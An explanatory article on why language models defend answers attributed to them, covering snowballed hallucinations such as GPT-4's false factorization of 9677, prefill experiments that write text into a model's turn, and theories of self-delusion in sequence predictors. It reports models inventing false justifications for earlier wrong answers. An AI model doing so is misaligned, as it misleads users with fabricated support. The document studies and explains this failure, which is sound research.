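# How language models defend and rationalize answers attributed to them

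## How a model's earlier text becomes its own answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues text. When the model's part of a conversation contains a wrong answer, the model often goes on to support it. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 stated that 9677 is not a prime number because 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 denied that 13 divides 9677. Zhang, Press and colleagues, who reported the case in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), call the false factorization a snowballed hallucination, a claim that the model makes to support an earlier error but rejects when asked about it separately.

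A lack of knowledge alone therefore does not explain the false multiplication. GPT-4 could answer the question about 13, but made the error after it had already denied that the number was prime. Related behaviours include being more confident in an answer labelled as the model's own, failing to correct that answer, and accepting answers that somebody else wrote into the model's turn.

People also defend positions they have committed to, and psychologists attribute part of this to a motive to be consistent. Something similar may happen in a language model. Or perhaps a program that continues text will normally follow a wrong answer with reasons for it. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing something about how an answer comes to count as the model's own.

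### One token at a time

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) formally describes a model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the first n tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The context is all the text the model reads at a given step, including its own output so far.

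Before the model samples a token, "No" is one of several candidates, perhaps only slightly more likely than "Yes". Once sampled, "No" becomes part of the input, just like the user's question, and nothing in the text shows how close the probabilities were. The model cannot delete the word, but it may correct it in the tokens that follow.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes/no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot never picks one and only produces answers that fit those it has already given. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

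Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose two secret words both fit a game of Hangman so far, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The public conversation is the same whichever word is the secret, so a model that reads only that conversation has the same distribution of replies in both cases. But the two words require different replies, so the model cannot guarantee both that the word stays secret and that its replies fit one fixed word.

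The conversation is almost the only record a model has of what it has said. Many current models, however, write hidden reasoning before they answer, which could include a secret word or a doubt about an answer. Baldelli and colleagues note that standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning between turns, although some interfaces keep it for part of a task, for instance while the model is using tools.

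The other qualification concerns the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while reading each token. Later computation can draw on the states of earlier tokens, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses this fact to argue against the view that models cannot in principle examine their own past states. For example, in an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers placed the out-of-place word "bread" in a model's response, and in the next turn the model said it was an accident. When they also inserted a pattern representing "bread" into the model's internal states from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended.

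Without such tampering, however, these states depend only on the tokens, so the same sequence produces the same states whether the model or someone else wrote it. The model can use them to detect that a word was not what it had been about to write, but not to identify who put it there.

### Role labels and prefill

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a template joins the messages and adds markers to show whether each comes from the user, the assistant (the model) or the system (the developer's general instructions). Many templates also label the output of tools. The markers are a convention and can differ even between chat models trained from the same base model. Many templates end the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of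 replying.

Within a conversation, the role label makes a passage the model's own, and anyone who controls the transcript can put that label on any text. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the service by default keeps no memory between requests, so the developer sends the whole conversation each time. Developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's.

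Researchers exploit this with a technique called prefill. They write text into the assistant's turn, and the model then continues it or accounts for it as if the model had written it. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for text in a final assistant message that Claude continues directly. One of its examples asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant and starts Claude's reply with "The answer is (", so that the next token must be the letter of an option. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject such requests, but developers can still write whole assistant turns earlier in the conversation.

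In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) attributed text to models in three ways. For example, if a model reliably preferred indie games to blockbusters, the experimenters could write part of its reasoning in favour of blockbusters, stopping mid-sentence. They could also write the first 25 or so words of its visible answer, or invent a complete earlier turn in which it chose blockbusters and then have the user ask for a final answer. Models sometimes return to their usual preference or disown the text.

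Prefill is useful because it separates the content of an answer from its source. An experimenter can give a model an error it would never have made, or keep the words fixed and change only the label. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) change only the label in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placing the same message in the assistant's, the user's or the system's role. They defend using text that the model did not generate by arguing that a deployed model, too, has only its context as a record of what it wrote.

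### What training contributes

Developers train these models in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text and produces a base model. The second turns the base model into an assistant, partly by training it on conversations with role labels. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes the company's models as trained to operate on alternating user and assistant turns.

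Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a model's habit of standing by its answers could come from either stage. Pretraining text is full of people defending what they have said, and assistant training might strengthen the habit, weaken it or tie it to the assistant's label.

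Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, offers some evidence on the division. The experiment asks a model two different yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether chess is physically demanding. Armstrong inserts the first answer, Yes or No, in the model's own turn and measures the effect on the second:

coupling = log-odds of a second Yes after "Yes" − log-odds of a second Yes after "No"

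The two conversations differ in only one token, so that token must cause any difference in the second answer. Armstrong ran this comparison on 3,600 question pairs in 22 openly available models, including three base models with assistant-trained counterparts. The inserted answer moved the probability of a second Yes by an average of 7 to 15 percentage points in the base models and 9 to 17 points in their counterparts. So an earlier answer can influence a later one even without assistant training.

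Assistant training seems to change the direction of the influence. In the base version of Mistral-7B, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely in 93% of question pairs, compared with 48% in the assistant version. The other two matched pairs of models showed smaller drops, from 74% to 52% and from 63% to 44%. In another model, the figure rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong replaced instructions to answer as a survey respondent with instructions to act as a helpful assistant. A fixed tendency to repeat earlier answers would not produce these changes. But the reversals do not show that the models became less consistent, because consistent answers to different questions can differ. For example, someone who calls chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Three matched pairs of models is also a small sample.

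### Two accounts of commitment

The conditioning account holds that models stay committed to past answers only because they predict text that fits the context. In the version put forward by Zhang and colleagues, models learn to write continuations consistent with the prompt and their own prior output, so once "Yes" or "No" is in the context, a coherent explanation has to agree with it. After "9677 is not prime", the text that fits best is a factorization, but 9677 is prime, so the model writes a false one. The account also readily explains the model's behavior in the separate session, where the context contains no answer to support.

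According to the motive account, a model has something like a drive to be, or appear, consistent with what it has said. This drive need not involve feelings, only a process that treats the model's own commitments differently from other text and tends to protect them. The account is somewhat plausible, because a model that has absorbed so much human behaviour may also have absorbed the human concern for consistency. In the *persona selection model*, a shorter post on the theory of Marks and colleagues, Anthropic describes human-like behaviour as the apparent default of current training and says it would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

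The accounts are harder to tell apart than they first appear. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the underlying model has no beliefs or goals of its own but can play a character who seems to have them. If the model accurately predicts what a proud, stubborn character would write next, its text will look just as stubborn. Role labels are also part of the context, so a defender of the conditioning account can cite them to explain why a model treats its own messages differently.

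A model's behaviour can therefore show a real effect without revealing its cause. GPT-4 did invent a factorization for 9677, and it would have misled a user who relied on it, whichever account is right. Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. Cognitive dissonance theory attributes changes of attitude to discomfort at a conflict between beliefs and actions, whereas Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people infer their attitudes from their own actions. The two theories predict many of the same results.

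### Observations that could separate them

The most direct test is whether a model defends the same text more strongly when it is labelled as the model's own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested something close to this with 78 moral dilemmas and eight models, drawing on psychological theories of commitment and dissonance. They took a position the model did not favour and described it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed if it then gave that position a higher probability than its original choice. GPT-4o committed in 91% of cases when the position was described as its own, 44% when it was described as the user's and 17% when it was described as another AI's. In the five newer models, the rate for the model's "own" answers exceeded the rate for another AI's by only 5 to 27 percentage points.

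These results show that attribution affects whether a model adopts a position, but not that it affects whether the model defends it. When Wang and Koch argued against the planted position, GPT-4o kept it in about 24% of the cases where it had committed to it, regardless of whose answer it was said to be. They also attributed the answer with a phrase in the prompt ("your previous answer"), not by an assistant label on a real message. Even an effect clearly due to such a label would be only initial evidence for the motive account, because the model could be imitating people in its training text, who also tend to stand by what others remind them they said.

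Theories that posit a motive predict a stronger effect in people who chose freely and feel responsible for the result. Researchers can't test this in a model simply by comparing an answer it wrote with the same answer inserted by someone else. If the tokens match and no hidden reasoning survives, the model has the same input in both cases and must give the same distribution of replies. A model's own answers also tend to be ones it already favoured, so a simple comparison of chosen and inserted answers would confuse choice with prior preference. Researchers can instead vary whether the conversation describes the model as having chosen a position or having been told to take it. Armstrong's inserted answers show that some influence occurs without actual choice, but not whether the appearance of choice would add to it.

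Another test is whether a model maintains a claim after recognizing that it is false. In the 9677 case, the model recognized the error in a different session, which rules out simple ignorance, but the two statements never appeared in the same conversation. A stricter test would have the model state, within the same conversation, that 13 does not divide 9677. If it still maintained the factorization, fit with the context would be a strained explanation, because the context would contain the refutation. A retraction would be less informative. The conditioning account predicts one, since writers who notice a slip usually correct it, but a speaker who wants to appear consistent may also drop a claim that has become indefensible.

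Finally, if a model defends an answer because of a drive to reduce some internal conflict, anything else that reduces the conflict should weaken the defence, even while the answer remains in the context. To test this, an experimenter might let the model blame the error on a faulty tool, or affirm some unrelated value, before asking about the answer again. The conditioning account predicts no particular effect from this step beyond how the added words change the likely continuation. The experiment therefore needs a control passage of similar length and tone that does not offer a way to reduce the conflict.

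## How one wrong answer leads to false explanations

The false factorization of 9677 could have been a fluke, so Zhang and colleagues tested how often models support their errors in this way. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, designed so that models would often answer wrongly and their explanations for wrong answers would be easy to check. Every question within a set has the same correct answer, so justifying any wrong answer in that set takes the same kind of false claim.

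In the first set, the question is whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The number is always prime, so a model that answers No can only back this up with a false factorization. In the second set, the question is whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college. No senator did, so a model that answers Yes has to misdescribe a real person or invent one to support its answer. In the third set, the question is whether a traveller can get from one given city to another using a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. This is never possible, so any route the model offers must include a flight that isn't on the list or two flights that don't connect.

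### The check in a separate session

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat got most of the questions wrong, and they followed every wrong answer with a justification. The researchers then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. For example, GPT-4 answered that 10733 is not prime and gave the false factorization 3 × 3577 as the reason. In the new session, it answered that 3 does not divide 10733. It also named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it answered that Hale's college was Bowdoin.

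| Model | Errors on primes | Errors on senators | Errors on flights | False claims recognized (average of the three sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 31% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 50% | 53% | 97% | 94% |

The researchers did not count a false claim as a snowballed hallucination if the model endorsed it again in a separate session. GPT-4, for instance, falsely stated in both sessions that Senator Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth. Recognition rates varied by task. GPT-3.5 recognized 97% of its bad routes but only 37% of its false factorizations. When the researchers repeated the test in March 2024 with the versions then available, GPT-3.5 recognized 91% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognized 93%.

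### Two conditions for snowballing

Zhang and colleagues predicted these errors for questions that meet two conditions. The first is that the model states its answer before its reasons, as people usually do with yes/no questions. GPT-4 began 95.67% of its replies with Yes or No, and GPT-3.5 began 98.40% of its replies that way.

The other condition is that the problem takes more steps than the model can carry out before that first token. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a fixed amount of computation per token, however hard the question. Merrill and Sabharwal show that in a single step a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which can be split into parts that a computer can work on in parallel. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, finding a route through a network of flights is outside this class, and Zhang and colleagues argue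 that testing whether a number is prime is too. The theory applies only above a certain problem size, so it doesn't rule out a model answering a question about 12 flights in one step. It also doesn't cover the senator questions, although these seem to require a search through many people.

Together, the conditions force the model to answer before it has worked through the problem. Some of its answers will be wrong, and any explanation that supports a wrong answer must contain something false.

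The first word of an answer may be only a guess. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, mixed the 500 primes with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. When they asked for only a Yes or No, two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right 50% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a similar test with composites that had no small factors, and concludes that all four versions were guessing, each with its own default answer.

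This makes it harder to see the false factorizations as the models defending a conviction, since they seem to have had none. On the conditioning account, a "No" in the context is enough to produce the false factorizations. But a drive to *appear* consistent could also produce them without any conviction.

The first word of a reply doesn't always determine the model's conclusion. Chen and colleagues show the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answering "No" when asked whether 17077 is prime, then stating that no odd number up to about 130 divides it and concluding that it is prime. The prompt had asked for step-by-step thinking, and a description of a checking procedure can plausibly lead to either answer. Zhang and colleagues also saw GPT-4 admit its initial mistake in a small number of cases.

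### What changes when reasoning comes first

If models go wrong because they answer too early, having them reason first should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question. The average error rate fell from 83% to 4% for GPT-4 and from 60% to 9% for GPT-3.5, but stayed at 67% for LLaMA-2.

GPT-4 still made 58 errors in 1,500 questions, and 55 of them came with a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Snowballing therefore still occurred in about 95% of its errors, even though the number of cases had dropped from 1,086 to 55. It can persist because the model's reasoning is also output, which goes into the context like any other text. In one reply, GPT-3.5 wrote that a traveller had three options from city E, when there were only two. Like an early "Yes", the wrong count led to further errors. GPT-3.5 listed a non-existent flight to city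 C as the third option and built the rest of the route on it.

The prompt also worked poorly on questions that combined three problems, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. GPT-4 got 57% of these wrong and GPT-3.5 got 60%. The researchers read the replies and found that the models had gone back to committing to answers too early.

Other researchers have directly varied whether a model gives its answer or its reasoning first. In a small preliminary test in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) asked GPT-3.5 the same 30 questions both ways and got contradictory replies to seven. Xie also shows that a version of Claude compared 9.11 and 9.9 correctly when asked normally but got it wrong when told to answer first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that a prompt designed to structure a model's reasoning stops helping if the model has to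 put its conclusion first.

These comparisons don't show whether the answer's position matters or the moment at which the model settles it, because the two coincide in an ordinary model. Diffusion language models start from a blank text of fixed length and fill it in over many passes, settling the tokens they are most confident about first, so they can place an answer at the top and still settle it late. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, found that Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, lost up to 67% of its accuracy when it had to answer first, while the diffusion model LLaDA lost at most 14%. LLaDA settled its answers to simple additions after about 10 of 256 passes, but took about 63 when the problem also involved multiplication.

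When a model settles on an answer therefore seems to matter more than where the answer appears in the text. Training matters too, since a diffusion model derived from an ordinary one lost up to 46% in accuracy. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the explanations were false, so their results are more relevant to the first error than to how a model defends it.

### Why changing the temperature did not help

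Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values give other tokens a better chance. Zhang and colleagues used zero in their main experiment and then tried 0.6 and 0.9. GPT-4's error rate stayed almost the same, at 83% for temperatures of zero and 0.6 and 82% for 0.9. At 0.9, it still recognized about 85% of its false claims.

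One would expect this if the two conditions are the cause. Temperature changes the probabilities after the model has computed them, so it gives the model no extra steps to solve the problem. It can occasionally turn a wrong "No" into a right "Yes", but only by luck, and whichever word the model outputs stays in the context.

Beam search seemed more promising because it keeps several candidate replies going at once and favours the one with the highest overall probability. A reply that started badly could therefore be dropped once its explanation became implausible. With ten candidates, LLaMA-2 made fewer errors on primes (35% instead of 50%) but more on senators (73% instead of 53%), and its average error rate did not change. Evidently, a wrong answer and its false explanation can together be a very probable text, not just the result of one unlucky token.

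### Did the model know that the claim was false?

On a conference poster, Zhang and colleagues state that the high recognition rates show that the models have the knowledge they need to see their mistakes. But the separate-session check does not establish that GPT-4 knew its factorization was false while writing it.

The second question starts a new computation. To write "13 × 745", the model has to produce numbers that complete an explanation, but when asked whether 13 divides 9677, it only has to judge a number it has been given. Models often perform differently on these two tasks even when there is no earlier error to defend. *RankAlign* (2025) calls this the generator-validator gap: a model generates answers that it does not confirm as correct, or the reverse. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the gap to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, and finds in experiments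 with made-up facts that it is robust only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. *UQ* (2025) reports that on very hard questions, the ability to check answers grows faster than the ability to produce them. Some of the claims that GPT-4 rejected may therefore have been ordinary generation errors, which it would have made even without an earlier answer to support.

The wording of the check is also a problem. The researchers do not report how often the models rejected true claims. This omission matters most for the primes, where every factor they asked about was false. A model that answers No to every question would deny that 9677 is prime, deny that 13 divides it, and count as having snowballed. In the March 2024 rerun, GPT-4 wrongly denied that 494 of the 500 numbers were prime and then rejected 97% of its own factorizations, which is the pattern such a habit would produce.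 GPT-3.5 can't have had this habit in 2023, when it rejected only 37% of its factorizations.

The other two sets are better evidence because the original error is a Yes and the later rejection is a No, so a fixed preference for either word cannot explain both. GPT-4 also judged claims about the same person differently, confirming that Hale had represented New Hampshire and rejecting only the claim about his college. In the flight questions, the full list of flights was in the context both times, so the model had all the information it needed to avoid the error.

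The check supports a more modest conclusion, that the models could often have rejected the claim if someone had presented it differently. Testing whether the earlier answer caused the claim requires a comparison that Zhang and colleagues did not make. An experimenter could ask for the flights leaving city K, with and without an earlier "Yes, there is a route" in the context. If the model invents a flight to city G only when the context includes that answer, then the answer caused the false claim.

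### Snowballing across model sizes

Newer evidence comes from longer texts. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models write about a range of topics. The models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A Claude model with web search then split the responses into individual factual claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. From consecutive claims, Chakrabarti computed a relative risk:

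relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) ÷ P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

A relative risk of 1 would mean that errors are equally common after a wrong claim and after a correct one, and a relative risk of 2 would mean that they are twice as common after a wrong claim. Across all responses, the relative risk rose from 1.28 in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest.

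Errors could also cluster because some topics are harder. If a model knows nothing about an obscure painter, most of its claims about the painter will be wrong, whether or not one error leads to another. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the calculation using only mixed responses, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim. The relative risk rose from 1.08 to 1.71, so topic difficulty explains a good part of the clustering but apparently not all of it.

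| Model | Relative risk, all responses | Relative risk, mixed responses | Unsupported after a supported claim (mixed) | Unsupported after an unsupported claim (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.28 | 1.08 | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.93 | 1.40 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.25 | 1.54 | 39% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.85 | 1.71 | 29% | 50% |

The error rates in Chakrabarti's study only partly support its conclusion that bigger models snowball faster. In mixed responses, an unsupported claim raises the chance of another by 6 percentage points in the smallest model and by 20 or 21 points in each of the other three. Beyond 1.7 billion parameters, the relative risk (the error rate after an unsupported claim divided by the rate after a supported one) keeps rising only because larger models make fewer errors after supported claims. The smallest model's relative risk could not exceed 1.35,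 because it gets 74% of claims wrong even after a supported one.

The control for difficulty is also incomplete, because a single response can cover both familiar and obscure facts. A biography might be accurate about a scientist's discoveries but wrong about several details of her childhood. Chakrabarti also finds that errors become more common towards the end of a response, which alone would make neighbouring claims similar in accuracy. The study did not ask the models to judge their claims separately. It measures how errors cluster within a response, which is broader than snowballing in the original sense, where a later claim supports an earlier one and the model rejects the later claim when judging it separately.

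To investigate the cause more directly, Chakrabarti ran a larger model alongside the smaller one and made the smaller one less likely to choose tokens to which the two models assigned unusually different probabilities. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. Some of the reduction may come from the larger model's greater knowledge.

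A narrower version of the intervention covered only the words between two consecutive errors and prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. But the experiment included only cases where the second claim had been wrong, so almost any disturbance would have made some of those claims true. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention prevented 33% to 39% of the second errors, but half of the claims that follow an error in that model's mixed responses are supported even without it.

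### Models that reason before they answer

Chakrabarti ran every model with thinking mode off and excluded reasoning chains from the study. The results therefore do not directly apply to the many current models that write hidden reasoning before they reply. Such a model can try divisors of 9677 before its first visible word. Neither of the two conditions then needs to hold, unless the model had already settled on an answer internally before writing anything.

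But hidden reasoning is still text that the model continues, so errors can build up inside it. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes false statements that appear mid-reasoning and contradict knowledge the model has, and attributes them to the influence of the context. Longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to correct itself, and *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) argues that a proper test must count both corrections and new errors.

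In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models about the technical documents that define internet protocols and examined the answers that were wrong. For questions based on correct facts, the models corrected or rejected 54% of the false claims they had introduced in their reasoning and used the other 46%. Because the researchers selected wrong answers, these figures do not measure how common snowballing is in ordinary use. When the researchers edited the reasoning to fix errors, the outcome changed in only 22.5% of cases. If a false sentence were the sole cause of what follows, fixing it should have helped more often. The model may instead have lacked the relevant knowledge, or something else in the context may have led it back to the same answer.

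False statements in the question can also lead a model to write false explanations. In another part of the study, Lu and colleagues planted about three false statements in each question. In some cases the model noticed a planted error and still made up further false details that fitted the question. A drive to be consistent with its own statements does not readily explain this, because the planted statements came from the user. The conditioning account does explain it, since it predicts that a model will write false support for whatever the context treats as settled. A habit of agreeing with users, acquired in assistant training, would also explain it.

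## Why a text predictor treats its own output as evidence

On the simplest conditioning account, a model supports an earlier answer because supporting text fits the context. In the stronger version that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) developed in *Shaking the foundations*, a predictor can become more confident that an answer is right merely because it produced that answer.

Their argument starts from the fact that writers often know things they don't put in the text. Someone who writes "No, that number isn't prime" has probably checked. A model trained to predict such people learns to treat "No" as evidence of what the writer knew, which is a sound inference when a person wrote the text. But when the model samples "No" itself, nothing has been checked, and the model still makes the same inference because the word appears in its context like any other.

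### Seeing an action and taking one

The lawn sprinkler example in *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) makes the mistake easier to see. A farmer who sees that the sprinkler has been running can infer that the season is probably dry, since people water more in dry months. If she turns it on herself, she learns nothing about the season. Statisticians call the first case conditioning on an event and the second intervening, which they write as do(·).

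Ortega and colleagues consider an expert who knows a hidden fact, θ, and takes an action, a. An observation, o, then shows how the action turned out. A model learns from many records of a and o, but never sees θ. It then has to act in the expert's place, and afterwards there are two ways to work out the probability of θ:

conditioning: p(θ | a, o) = p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a) ÷ Σ p(θ′) × p(a | θ′) × p(o | θ′, a)

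intervening: p(θ | do(a), o) = p(θ) × p(o | θ, a) ÷ Σ p(θ′) × p(o | θ′, a)

p(θ) is the probability of the hidden fact before anyone acts, p(a | θ) is the probability that the expert takes action a when θ is true, and p(o | θ, a) is the probability of the outcome given both. The sum Σ runs over every possible value θ′ of the hidden fact, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The formulas differ only in the term p(a | θ), which treats the action as evidence of what the actor knew. The term should be included if the expert acted, but not if the model acted without knowing θ, because the action then carries no information about θ. A model that predicts the next item from everything before it includes the term in both cases.

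### The prize-or-frog game

The smallest example of the problem has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and the model learns from records of the expert's games.

When the model only observes the expert, it correctly gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

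Now the model has to choose. It still gives each box 50%, so it picks at random, and suppose it picks box 1. Before it sees what is inside, conditioning gives:

p(prize in box 1 | a = 1) = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding a prize, and it would have done the same had it picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Treating the choice as an intervention rather than as evidence leaves the probability at 0.5, which is correct.

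If the box turns out to contain the frog, intervening correctly implies that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning gives zero divided by zero, because no expert would have opened the wrong box.

### When bad results do not correct the mistake

Real experts make mistakes, so a model trained on them would not become completely certain, and bad results might then correct it. Ortega and colleagues examined this using a five-lever slot machine. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

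They ran the model for 20 rounds, three times with each formula. In one conditioning run, it pulled lever 3 in 19 rounds, although lever 1 was the best and lever 3 paid out only five times. It settled on lever 2 in another conditioning run and on lever 1 in the third. In all three runs with intervening, it settled on lever 1.

Losing did not help because the predictor also counted the pull itself as evidence. The expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 when it is the best lever as when another lever is (60% against 10%). A loss on lever 3 is only a third as likely when it is the best (25% against 75%). Multiplying these ratios gives 2, so each losing pull doubles the odds that lever 3 is the best rather than lever 1. If the predictor instead treats its pull as an intervention, the same loss cuts those odds to a third.

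Three runs are only an illustration, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar game more systematically, with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination of settings. Where conditioning failed, the model kept pulling whichever lever it chose first, and was right in one run out of five. A slight change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could determine whether it failed. The model coped with noisier feedback when the expert made *more* mistakes, presumably because an unreliable expert's actions are weaker evidence.

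Swamy and colleagues also found the problem in trained neural networks. A simulated robot had to run at a speed that only the expert knew. Networks trained on recordings of the expert did worse when they could see their own last five steps than when they could not. Engineers who train self-driving cars on human driving have reported a similar problem, in which the cars keep repeating their last steering or braking action.

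### From levers to words

A language model's actions are the words it writes. Ortega and colleagues use θ for anything the human writers knew, felt or intended that the model cannot see. If a user writes the first and third words of a sentence and the model writes the second, only the user's words are evidence about θ, but an ordinary language model treats all three as evidence.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its input at the next step then names Maxwell as the author. People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so the model continues as though Maxwell wrote the paper.

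The same reasoning applies to prime numbers. Here is an illustration with invented figures. A model gives a number a 50% chance of being prime and happens to sample "No". Suppose that writers who answer "Yes" or "No" to such questions are right 95% of the time. Then:

p(not prime | "No") = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

p(not prime | do("No")) = 0.5

Conditioning on its own output takes the model from complete uncertainty to 95% confidence, although it has no new information about the number. The false factorizations may come from the same inference, since a writer who knows that a number isn't prime can often name a factor.

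In this example, the model's final confidence equals the assumed reliability of the writers. If they were right only 60% of the time, its confidence would rise to just 60%. So the theory predicts that models will be less committed to an answer when the context suggests that whoever gave it was guessing.

The theory also requires a hidden fact that influences both the action and what follows. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem disappears without one, and that it is small when the rest of the context already reveals the fact. Strictly speaking, nothing is hidden in a question about 9677, since the number fully determines the answer. But if a model can't work out the answer before its first word, the effect is much the same as if the answer were hidden. If the model works through the problem first, its "Yes" or "No" adds little to what the working already shows. This fits the large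 drop in GPT-4's errors when Zhang and colleagues asked it to think step by step.

All this describes an ideal predictor, and Ortega and colleagues did not test a language model. The closest evidence is in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), where Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave Google's Gemma2 models a choice of ten buttons and a record of earlier presses and rewards. The researchers repeated one press up to 100 times in the record. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when it gave low rewards, but the model with 27 billion did so 14% of the time.

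The small model's behaviour resembles that in the slot machine runs, but it could be simply copying the presses without inferring anything about what the player knew. Also, a random procedure generated the presses, not the model. The larger model's result is harder to interpret. It may have inferred from the poor rewards that the player was no expert, in which case the presses were not good evidence and ignoring them was correct.

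### What further training can repair

Douglas and colleagues argue that more data or a larger model would not fix the underlying problem, because the model's predictions about its training data may already be perfect. They imagine a trader who always knows whether a stock will rise or fall, and so profits from every trade. A model that sees only the trades and their profits learns, correctly, that this trader's trades make money. When the model trades by itself, it buys or sells at random and predicts a profit each time, but loses money half the time.

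Training the model on its own trades and their real results fixes this problem. Half of those trades lose money, so the model learns that its own trades don't predict where the price is going. Douglas and colleagues prove that a model retrained in this way learns the probabilities that intervening would give. The model needs to see only what actually happened, not the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues had proposed a more demanding method, in which an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would do after each of the model's own actions.

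Douglas and colleagues tested their remedy on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five were random. The experts in the training data knew all 15, so they flipped a switch only with good reason. A small transformer trained on their games learned the ten fixed settings but could only guess the rest. Yet once the model had flipped some of those five, it predicted that the lock would open, as the lock would have done for an expert.

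The researchers measured how far these predictions were from the true probabilities, where zero means no difference. The model scored 1.386, the score for being certain that the lock was open when the real chance was one in four. After training on its own games, with failures marked as failures, it scored 0.177. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training had mostly corrected the model's confidence in its guesses rather than the guesses themselves.

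The real outcomes are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text goes back into the training data without them, learning from it will only confirm the model's errors. Assistant training falls between these two cases. Developers often have the model write answers and then reward the good ones, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this reduces self-delusion. But a human rater may not notice that 13 × 745 isn't 9677, whereas a padlock either opens or doesn't. If raters reward a confident false explanation, the model gets no sign that its first word was a guess.

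Douglas and colleagues tested only small models on simple games, but Schmied and colleagues offer some evidence from a language model. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 by rewarding good choices it made after reasoning in its own words. With up to ten repetitions in the record, the rate at which it chose the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%. With many repetitions, it still chose that button too often.

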